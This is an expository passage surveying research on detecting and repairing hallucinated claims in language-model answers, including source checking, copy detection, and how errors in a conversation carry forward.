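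Part of this severity comes from having only 30 labelled examples. With so few, the formula for a 95% target selects the highest of the 30 scores, so one high-scoring false claim can set the threshold for every later answer. The scores also measured how closely claims matched the retrieved passages, so the results don't show how much text a filter based on resamples would remove. A score that better separated true claims from false ones would give the same guarantee while removing less text.

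### Deleting, hedging and checking

A checker doesn't have to delete a flagged claim. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways of repairing 916 answers that a detector had flagged. The detector checked claims against a source document instead of resamples, but the choice of what to do with a flagged claim is the same.

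Human annotations showed that about 40% of the flagged claims were unsupported. Deleting every flagged claim left 64% of the text on average, while rewriting them where possible left 80%. For example, one answer said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting kept the prison term.

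Rewriting also left more errors than deletion did. Three language models judged the repaired answers, and all three found unsupported content least often after deletion. Depending on the judge, deletion lowered the share of answers with unsupported content by 4 to 39 percentage points, and rewriting lowered it by 2 to 28. The third method, which replaced a claim with text from the source, fell between the two but could change the subject. In one restaurant description, a sentence about the menu replaced a claim about the ambience, and the replacement still scored as a success on the measure of retained text.

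Another option is to make a doubtful claim less specific. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, have a model write increasingly vague versions of each uncertain claim. A full date of birth might become a month and year, then just a year. The model rates its confidence in each version, and the method keeps the most specific one whose rating passes a threshold.

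Researchers tested five models on two sets of long factual answers and compared error rates at different levels of retained information. Averaged over those levels, the error rate was up to 35.6% lower when they made uncertain claims vaguer than when they removed them. The vaguer claims preserved information that deletion would have lost.

Removing a detail from a claim works best when the resamples agree on the main fact and differ on that detail. Varnholt never won a national engineering prize, but three resamples say that she won one in other years, so removing the year would raise the false claim's support count from 0 to 3. The claim about the bees would still be withheld, because no resample mentions her retirement.

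A checker can also leave the claim in place and mark it as uncertain. This keeps the claim about beekeeping, but it also keeps the one about the prize, and a reader may ignore the warning. Bouchard and colleagues warn that deleting claims makes an answer seem more confident, which could lead people to trust the errors that remain. Their software therefore also reports the original answer and the score of every claim, including the deleted ones.

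Checking flagged claims can preserve the true ones and remove the false ones, but it takes time or money. To see when it is worthwhile, suppose a true claim is worth 1 point, a false one loses L points, and 46% of the flagged claims are false, as in the less-supported half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims. Keeping a flagged claim is then worth 0.54 − 0.46L points on average, and deleting it is worth 0. If L is 1, keeping the claim is slightly better than deleting it. If L is 3, keeping it loses 0.84 points on average, so deleting it is much better. A perfect check would be worth 0.54 points per claim, minus the value of the time or money spent on it, because it would save every true claim and remove every false one.

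Real checks are imperfect. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that compares claims in medical answers with clinical guidelines and corrects those it rejects. The first drafts contained 284 confirmed hallucinations. After correction, 32 answers (1.7%) still had a genuine error. But only 45% to 51% of the claims that the checker rejected were hallucinations, and two independent checkers agreed only moderately. Most rejections concerned wording that shifted a medical threshold or the scope of a recommendation, which is hard to judge without careful reading.

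The second check also has to use new information. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that revises its own answer without outside feedback can preserve its errors or introduce new ones. Asking the same model whether Varnholt kept bees may only repeat the problem that made the claim uncertain, whereas her obituary could settle the question.

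## Looking for a second source in outside documents

Outside documents can expose errors that every resample repeats, such as the claim that the invented engineer Ilse Varnholt studied in Copenhagen. But the checker has to find the right document, read it correctly and work out whether further documents add new evidence.

### From a search to a count of sources

For each claim, the checker writes search queries, selects relevant passages, and has a language model judge whether they support the claim. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a checker called SAFE that does this with web searches for every fact in a long answer. To count sources, a checker must also group the supporting documents by origin.

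Each claim has to keep enough context for the search to work. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation, and the checker would then wrongly reject the claim.

Suppose a search for Varnholt finds her obituary, three websites that copied it, a history of the firm she worked for, and a register of engineering graduates in Aarhus.

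| Claim | Supporting documents | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Was a civil engineer | Obituary, three copies, firm's history, register | 3 |
| Kept bees in retirement | Obituary, three copies | 1 |
| Won a national prize in 1974 | None | 0 |
| Studied in Copenhagen | None (the register contradicts it) | 0 |

The last two claims both lack a source, but only the one about Copenhagen conflicts with a document. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, makes this distinction with three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. A claim counts as refuted only if a statement in the evidence contradicts it. Without this rule, a simple judge treats claims that the evidence doesn't mention as refuted, and so overcounts false claims.

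A claim's absence from a document is stronger evidence against it when the document is meant to be complete. The firm's history may leave out a prize, but if a complete list of the prize's winners doesn't include Varnholt, the claim is almost certainly false.

Most checkers stop once they find support, so they give a claim found in one obituary the same verdict as a claim found in five unrelated archives. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas, 2026) reports that most automated systems take their evidence from a single knowledge source and ignore whether others disagree. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares eight groups of earlier benchmarks and methods and finds none that tested whether sources were independent.

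### How accurate document checks are

Manakul and colleagues tried replacing SelfCheckGPT's 20 resamples with one Wikipedia paragraph, and the effect depended on how the method compared the texts. For each variant, the table shows the AUPRC on their harder test, where guessing scores 0.297, and the correlation between its passage scores and human scores.

| Comparison method | AUPRC, resamples | AUPRC, one paragraph | Correlation, resamples | Correlation, one paragraph |
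|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.532 | 0.653 | 0.783 | 0.859 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.452 | 0.481 | 0.741 | 0.788 |
| Question answering | 0.401 | 0.454 | 0.611 | 0.573 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.460 | 0.406 | 0.582 | 0.587 |
| Rarest word | 0.410 | 0.315 | 0.647 | 0.287 |

The language model gained the most from the paragraph. The rarest-word method did much worse because a single paragraph is so short that many of the words in true sentences are missing from it too. The researchers also supplied the right article for every person, an advantage that a real checker lacks.

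Checkers that have to do their own searching make many more mistakes. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't do well by approving everything. Search counts are averages over FaStFact-Bench and a second set.

| Checker | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims approved | Searches per answer |
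|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 0.61 | 50% | 19 |
| SAFE | 0.62 | 66% | 107 |
| FActScore | 0.65 | 47% | 36 |
| VeriFastScore | 0.65 | 36% | 16 |
| FIRE | 0.69 | 48% | 38 |
| EAVer with Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 36% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0.72 | 42% | 0 |

Even the best of these checkers approved more than a third of the unsupported claims. More searching did not improve the results. EAVer groups related claims, searches only when its judgment of a group is uncertain, and reuses what it finds. Its underlying model, Qwen3-8B, approved 90% of the unsupported claims before Zheng and colleagues trained it on examples of careful checking.

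The scores cover only claims that match the human annotators' wording closely enough. This affects FActScore most, because few of its claims matched. Claude Opus 4.8, without using search, also beat five of the six search-based checkers, so the scores partly reflect the quality of the model judging the claims.

People can also check a model's answers by searching. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of true and hallucinated answers. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third ran their own searches. Both groups with search results rated hallucinated answers lower than the first group did, but only the people who ran their own searches rated true answers higher.

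### Why independence matters

Suppose two websites each give the wrong year for an event 20% of the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong years. If the websites are independent, both give the right year with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Both give the same wrong year with probability 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10, or 0.004. When they agree, the year is right with probability 0.64/0.644, or 99.4%. If one website copies everything from the other, they always agree, but the year is right only 80% of the time.

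Many websites copy only part of their content. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, set out a model for this case, which builds on their work from 2009. If both sources have accuracy A, the copier takes a share c of its values from the other source, and there are n possible wrong values, then

both right = cA + (1 − c)A²

same wrong value = c(1 − A) + (1 − c)(1 − A)²/n

| Share copied | Both right | Same wrong value | Chance that an agreed value is right |
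|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.640 | 0.004 | 99.4% |
| A fifth | 0.672 | 0.043 | 94.0% |
| Half | 0.720 | 0.102 | 87.6% |
| All | 0.800 | 0.200 | 80.0% |

If a fifth of the values are copied, a value that two websites agree on is ten times as likely to be wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence when there are few possible wrong answers. With only one possible wrong answer, two independent websites that agree are right 94% of the time. A popular misconception also weakens the evidence, because it makes one wrong answer much more likely than the others. Different language models can share an error in a similar way.

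The same formulas help detect copying. If one source copies half its values from another, the two are about 25 times as likely to share a wrong value as independent sources are (0.102 against 0.004), but only 1.1 times as likely to share a right one. Ten shared right values therefore raise the odds of copying about threefold, far less than a single shared error does.

Using this requires knowing which values are wrong, which is what the program is meant to find out. Dong and colleagues solve this with a program that estimates which sources copy, uses that to estimate which values are true, updates its estimate of each source's accuracy, and repeats these steps until the estimates converge.

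They tested it on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against the names on the covers. Choosing the most common list was right for 71% of the books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and allowing for both copying and the shops' accuracy raised it to 87%. Also treating similar lists as partial support for each other raised it to 89%. How often a bookshop was copied was a poor guide to its quality, since a vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right for just 58% of the books.

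*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method works poorly when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few errors. Several sources may also copy from the same place, or from one another in a chain. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) reports that looking for copies made the search for true values 10 to 100 times slower, even with only 55 sources. A checker with a single claim about Varnholt's bees rarely has dozens of comparable values from the same two websites, so it has to look for copied text instead.

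### Copies in the news and on the web

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for text that closely matched an article from another outlet. They found a match for 18.9% of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out the matching article for many copies.

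They then labelled 150 of the matching pairs with help from an AI assistant. Of these, 52 were news agency stories, 40 were articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, 22 were other licensed content, 8 were press releases and 1 was an article republished by an aggregator. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by text such as login pages.

The matching program found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but it missed all 600 articles that three language models had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore tried a second test, which flags a later article if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations are new. The test caught 81% to 91% of the reworded articles, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 11 of 63 real articles that shared a source with an earlier one, because journalists who rewrite agency stories usually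 add details of their own. A count of sources based on either test will often be too high.

An error in an encyclopedia can spread to the sources later used to confirm it. In 2008 an American student jokingly added the name "Brazilian aardvark" to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia's editors later cited a newspaper article to support it. A checker would have found the name in both an encyclopedia and a newspaper, although both had it only because of the student's edit.

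Chatbots can now become part of such a loop. In 2024 the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented a condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens, and uploaded two fake studies about it. According to Futurism, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real within weeks. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that ChatGPT might suggest it to someone with sore eyes and pink eyelids. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the fake studies in a paper in *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, a search could have found two studies, a journal article and any web pages that repeated the chatbots' answers, all based on one hoax.

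### Whether language models discount copies

A language model that judges the evidence might notice that several documents have the same origin. Metales and colleagues tested this with false claims about invented people, so the models had almost no information except the reports in the prompt. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share a source | Three differently worded reports |
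|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Copies made the two smaller models accept claims much more often, and the note made no significant difference to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually accepted a claim after a single report, so copies could add little. The note strongly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers but did not lead it to count sources. It had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report, but accepted none with the note. With the note, it also rejected all the true claims about invented people.

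Repetition does not always have this effect. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that extra copies of a document rarely changed whether models answered questions correctly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *GraphEcho* that the effect depended on the model. They presented evidence for fictional scientific claims as a network of linked items, in which several paths could lead back to one study. Qwen3-4B gave the claims a probability of 88% with one path and 95% with either five paths from one study or five separate studies. GPT-5-mini's probability fell from 76% with one path to 72% with five paths from one study, but rose to 80% with five separate studies.

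A model can recognise that two sources share an origin and still count them as independent when combining evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 evidence from a clinical trial and two further papers, one from the same trial and one from an independent trial. In each of three medical cases, it picked out the independent trial in all ten attempts. But in a separate task that required combining the evidence, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts.

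An instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four in five attempts to none in each of two later cases, and GPT-5.5 still credited the independent trial. However, there were very few cases, and the instruction had mixed effects on other models. Training can help too. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the influence of repetition by 78% when government and social media sources disagreed.

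### Checkers that require independent sources

Some recent systems consider whether sources are independent. *AutoVerifier* (2026), which checks technical claims, gives less weight to sources that share authors or institutions or that cite one another closely. *GPE* (2026), a test set for fact-checking, instructs its search system to avoid retellings of the same source and look for missing primary sources.

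Zhao and colleagues apply a series of tests to an answer and the pages it cites. The main claim must cite a relevant page, have support from at least two cited sources, and trace back to at least two independent origins. Later tests check whether the answer mentions conflicts between sources and resolves them sensibly.

In the tests on 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by Tencent, 85 answers (33%) cited several pages that did not have independent origins. All 256 answers had already passed a check for correctness, so this false corroboration did not mean that an answer was wrong. Because the sample left out wrong answers, it can't show whether false corroboration is more common among them.

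Small models can learn to apply these tests. A trained model with 4 billion parameters got 84% of 1,160 test cases exactly right, compared with 38% before training. But the tests measure how well an answer is supported, and no truthful answer can pass the third test if only one origin exists. The claim about Varnholt's bees, for example, would fail it however reliable her obituary was.

### True facts with one legitimate source

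Metales and colleagues measured the downside of requiring two sources in a simulated news stream. Half of the true claims had only one independent source, and each false claim had one original report and ten copies.

| Rule for accepting a claim | True claims accepted | Copied false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Three reports | 25% | 100% |
| Two apparently independent sources | 50% | 57% |

The second rule rejected every true claim with a single source but accepted most of the false ones. The copy-detection program had an 8% chance of missing each copy, and the rule counted a missed copy as a new source. With ten copies, the program misses at least one with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. When 80% of the true claims had a single source, the rule accepted only 22% of them all.

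Removing copies without requiring a second source worked better. Metales and colleagues showed a language model one report from each group of copies and let it decide which claims to accept. Compared with showing every report, this reduced the share of copied false claims that four models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and reduced the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points. The method fails when two sources invent a story together, because neither is a copy.

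When a fact has only one source, the checker has to judge how reliable that source is. Dong and colleagues give each source a weight of nA/(1 − A), where A is the probability that the source is right and n is the number of possible wrong values. They multiply the weights of independent sources that agree. With ten possible wrong values, a source that is right 80% of the time has a weight of 40, and one that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 990.

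Suppose a parish register with 99% accuracy gives one year for Varnholt's birth, and two websites with 80% accuracy give another. Assume that a source that is wrong is equally likely to give any of ten wrong years. If the websites are independent, their year has about a 62% chance of being right. If one copied the other, they count as one source, and the register's year has about a 95% chance of being right. The register alone would be right 99% of the time, almost as often as two independent websites that agree when there is no register.

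A source's accuracy also depends on the kind of fact. A parish clerk who recorded a baptism in the week it took place had good evidence for the date. Varnholt's family, writing her obituary, would know whether she kept bees but might misremember the year she joined her firm. The firm's staff records would be better evidence for the year.

The checker should therefore trace a claim back to the earliest document that contains it and find out how its writer knew. AutoVerifier automates part of this. When one source cites another, it retrieves the cited source and checks whether it supports the claim. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives a fact-checking system written guidance based on the skills of human experts, including a ranking of sources by reliability and advice on tracing figures to their origin. In the bee example, the three websites would lead back to the obituary. The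 checker would then need to confirm that a real newspaper printed the obituary and that it concerns the same Ilse Varnholt.

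## Looking for a second mention in the same conversation

People often check a suspicious claim by asking about it again in the same chat. Suppose a chatbot recommends *Steel over Water* by Karen Holm, a nonexistent book about the invented engineer Ilse Varnholt. The user asks who wrote *Steel over Water*, and the chatbot answers "Karen Holm". This second mention is very weak evidence for the claim, because the name was already in the text the model was continuing.

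### Why agreement inside a chat counts for less

When a model answers a question in a chat, it draws on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. In a fresh chat it has only the question, so answers from separate chats are independent, and standard resampling relies on this. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) proves that a model which is sometimes right will almost certainly be right at least once in enough independent calls. This guarantee doesn't cover repeated questions in one chat, because a wrong first answer can make the later ones wrong too.

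For example, suppose a chatbot fabricates half of its book recommendations and names the same author again at the rates in the first two columns.

| | Same author again, real book | Same author again, fabricated book | Chance that the book is real if the author matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chat | 98% | 90% | 52% |
| Fresh chat | 80% | 10% | 89% |

If the model names the same author again in the same chat, the probability that the book is fabricated stays close to the initial 50%. If it names a different author, that probability rises to 83% in the same chat and 82% in a fresh one. However, asking in the same chat exposes only one fabricated book in ten, compared with nine in ten for a fresh chat. These rates are illustrative, but experiments support the idea that models tend to stay with what they have already written.

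### How errors carry forward

In an early demonstration, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that were too hard to answer in one step, such as whether 9677 is prime. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, but in a new session it correctly answered that 13 was not a factor. Across three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false justifications in a new session, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These figures don't show how many the models would have rejected in the original session.

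Newer models also reuse their fabrications. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, held three-turn conversations in which every answer had to cite sources and another model wrote the follow-up questions. On research topics, between 3.7% (DeepSeek-Reasoner) and 20.5% (GPT-5.2) of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. The follow-ups were new questions, so the models had little need to mention an old reference. They would probably repeat one more often if a user asked about it directly.

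The exact words in the context seem to matter a great deal. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that operate software tools and often repeat a command that has just failed. Telling the models not to repeat failed commands made no measurable difference, but replacing the command's text with a description of the failure eliminated exact repeats at temperature 0. Recognising an error doesn't always remove its influence. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse with a wrong draft in its context after correctly judging the draft to be wrong, although Nemotron models partly recovered.

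An error in the context can also mislead a checker who samples several answers. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) sampled 15 answers per question and found cases where misleading information in the prompt turned correct answers into wrong ones while measured uncertainty stayed low. If a checker regenerates the last answer of a long chat five times, all five answers depend on the same earlier text, so they aren't independent.

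### Planting a wrong answer

Researchers can measure this dependence by writing a wrong answer into the conversation and varying how often it appears. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) presented the wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply, then asked the question again. They used questions from GPQA Diamond, which have four options each, so the entropy of a model's choices ranges from 0 (no variation) to 2.

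| Model | Entropy with 0, 2, 5 and 10 planted answers | Wrong answers that match the planted one, with 2, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86, 0.46, 0.20, 0.00 | 70%, 90%, 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16, 1.00, 0.68, 0.48 | 64%, 72%, 77% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.78, 0.15, 0.07, 0.02 | 87%, 90%, 94% |

A model that picked wrong options at random would match the planted one a third of the time. With ten planted answers, Gemma's answers to each question no longer varied, so a detector based on disagreement would have flagged nothing.

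Accuracy also fell in larger models. On spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37% when wrong answers appeared as their own earlier replies, and by 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer. How well a model had answered a question beforehand was a poor predictor of how well it resisted the wrong answers.

The effect of repetition eventually levels off. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated one assertion up to 1,000 times in a single prompt to six small open models. Some answers changed almost immediately, some only after many repetitions, and others never.

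Their proof explains why, assuming an unlimited context window and a common way of encoding word positions. A model's attention mechanism takes a weighted average over the text, and once copies of the assertion fill most of the prompt, another copy hardly changes that average. The model's score for the asserted answer minus its score for its original answer therefore approaches a fixed value. Enough repetition will change the answer if that value is positive, but no amount will if it is negative, even when the original answer is wrong.

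### Whether a fresh chat is more accurate

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, chose questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings, then had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer for up to four turns. Once the model accepted the wrong answer, they asked the question again in the same chat and in a fresh one to compare the responses.

| Model | Correct in the same chat | Correct in a fresh chat |
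|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 100% | 87% |
| Six hosted models, combined | 91% | 86% |

The fresh chat helped Llama a lot but did not help in general. The two settings also used different wordings. When the final question was the same, Llama was right in 16 of 46 cases with the full history and in 42 of 46 with a history containing only the original question and a neutral reply. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant.

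User pressure caused these errors, and the models had already shown that they could give the right answer. When a model invents a book, there is no correct author it could give instead.

Reviewing a whole document gives similarly mixed results. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts. A review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh review. The main reason to open a new chat is therefore to get an independent answer to compare with the old one, even if the new answer is no more likely to be right.

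### Generating a second sentence

Some methods keep part of the context and remove the claim under test. In the best-known early version, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, looked for contradictions in four steps:

1. Extract a fact from a sentence as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "He", "was born" and a date.
2. Give the model the text before that sentence and the fact with its object left blank, and ask it to write the next sentence.
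3. Ask a language model to explain whether the two sentences contradict each other and then answer yes or no.
4. If they do, have the model remove the conflicting detail.

ChatGPT first gave the computer scientist William T. Freeman's birth date as 15 August 1955, then his birth year as 1960. Wikipedia gives 1957, so both were wrong. When two sentences contradict each other, at least one must be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. In 63% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false. If the original sentence was the false one in half of the remaining cases, it was false in about 82% of all contradictions.

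The main test used 360 descriptions of 30 subjects, written by GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The method produced a contradiction for 16% to 23% of the sentences, depending on the model. ChatGPT detected contradictions with an F1 score of 79% to 84%. This score does not cover false claims that a model repeated consistently, because it measures only how well ChatGPT recognised contradictions.

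The second version of a sentence is not fully independent of the first, because the prompt includes the preceding text. If a biography has already mistakenly called someone an architect, both versions of the next sentence may describe buildings that the person never designed.

### Asking who wrote it

References are easier to test for fabrication because a real one has fixed authors. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had each of six models produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics. They counted a title as fabricated if a web search for it in quotation marks found nothing. By this measure, 47% of GPT-4's titles were fabricated, and the share was higher for the other models.

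The study compared two kinds of questions about a reference. A direct question asks whether the reference exists, and the score is the share of ten answers that are yes. An indirect question asks who wrote it, and is repeated in three separate sessions. The model then estimates how much each pair of author lists overlaps, and the average overlap is the score. The idea for indirect questions comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for details.

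Indirect questions had an AUROC of 0.88 on GPT-4, and the best direct question had 0.89. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones on ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two kinds gave the best result for every model, though neither kind worked well on the smallest Llama 2 model.

Indirect questions fail when a title suggests a likely author. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Indirect questions can also wrongly flag a real paper as invented if the model can identify the title but not its authors.

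These results are from 2023, and newer models more often cite a real source for a claim it does not support. In the *HalluHard* conversations on research topics, 28% of the claims by GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had an incorrect reference, and 75% had either an incorrect reference or unsupported content. About 47% of the claims therefore had a correct reference that did not support them, a problem that asking who wrote the source would not reveal.

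### Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification

A model that gets a person's profession wrong may go on to invent a consistent career, and several biographies may contain the same mistake. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, address this by combining agreement across answers with a check inside each answer. Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, works as follows:

1. Draw five long answers and calculate each claim's support share.
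2. Turn the claim into up to three short questions, and ask the model each one several times without showing it the long answer.
3. Have the model estimate how far the replies contradict the claim and everything before it in the long answer.
4. Pass part of each contradiction score on to later claims, with less effect on claims further away.
5. Combine the result with the support share.

Suppose the contradiction scores for the first three claims in a biography are 0.8, 0 and 0, and a score's effect halves with each later claim. The penalties are then 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The second and third claims are penalized because they follow a doubtful one, even though no reply contradicts them.

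The tests covered six models, with 50 biographies and 50 other topics. On biographies, the method's average AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.841 for closeness in the claim-answer graph and 0.833 for counting the answers that support a claim. On the other topics, the method scored 0.740 and counting scored 0.723. For GPT-4o's biographies, the method was no better than closeness.

Passing doubt on to later claims contributed little. Without that step, the average for four of the models fell only from 0.856 to 0.849 on biographies. The method also used about 47% more tokens than the graph method. It seems most useful for long answers where an early mistake could affect many later claims.

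### One reference, two ways of asking

The table uses the *Steel over Water* example again and shows what the user can infer from each result. In the fresh chats, the user gives the title but not Karen Holm's name.

| What the user does | Result | What the user can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the author in the same chat | Karen Holm | Almost nothing, because the name is already there |
| Asks for the author in the same chat | A different name | At least one of the two attributions is wrong |
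| Challenges the reference in the same chat | The chatbot withdraws it | Little, because models also give up correct answers under pressure |
| Asks for the author in three fresh chats | Three different names | The book is probably fabricated, though the model may just not recall a real book's author |
| Asks for the author in three fresh chats | Karen Holm each time | The model links the title to Holm, but the book may still not exist |
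| Asks for the author in three fresh chats | "I don't know" each time | The model offers no support, but the book could be real and obscure |

Agreement should therefore count as evidence only if it comes from fresh chats, while a contradiction is a warning wherever it appears. The new question should leave out the suspected answer, since a user's suggestion can influence the model as much as its own earlier text. If the answer depends on a document, the user can supply it again without the old conversation. If all the fresh chats name Holm, the next step is to check a library catalogue.

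### Long chats and stored memories

There is little evidence about long conversations on factual topics. *HalluHard* had only three turns, over which hallucination rates rose for legal, research and medical questions but fell for programming, where the later questions were narrower. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) followed models for 100 turns and found that accuracy at the last turn fell as the researchers put more errors into the history. Larger models without extended reasoning were also affected. But the models had to carry out a long series of steps rather than recall facts.

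A new chat may also include information from earlier ones if the chatbot saves notes about them. If a note records that the user is looking for *Steel over Water* by Karen Holm, her name could be in the model's input before it answers. The closest evidence comes from models that carry out tasks with software. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that removing an error from such a model's history can make things worse if the effects of the error remain elsewhere. It is still unclear how much saved notes affect a chatbot's factual answers, so turning memory off before asking again is the safer way to get an independent answer.
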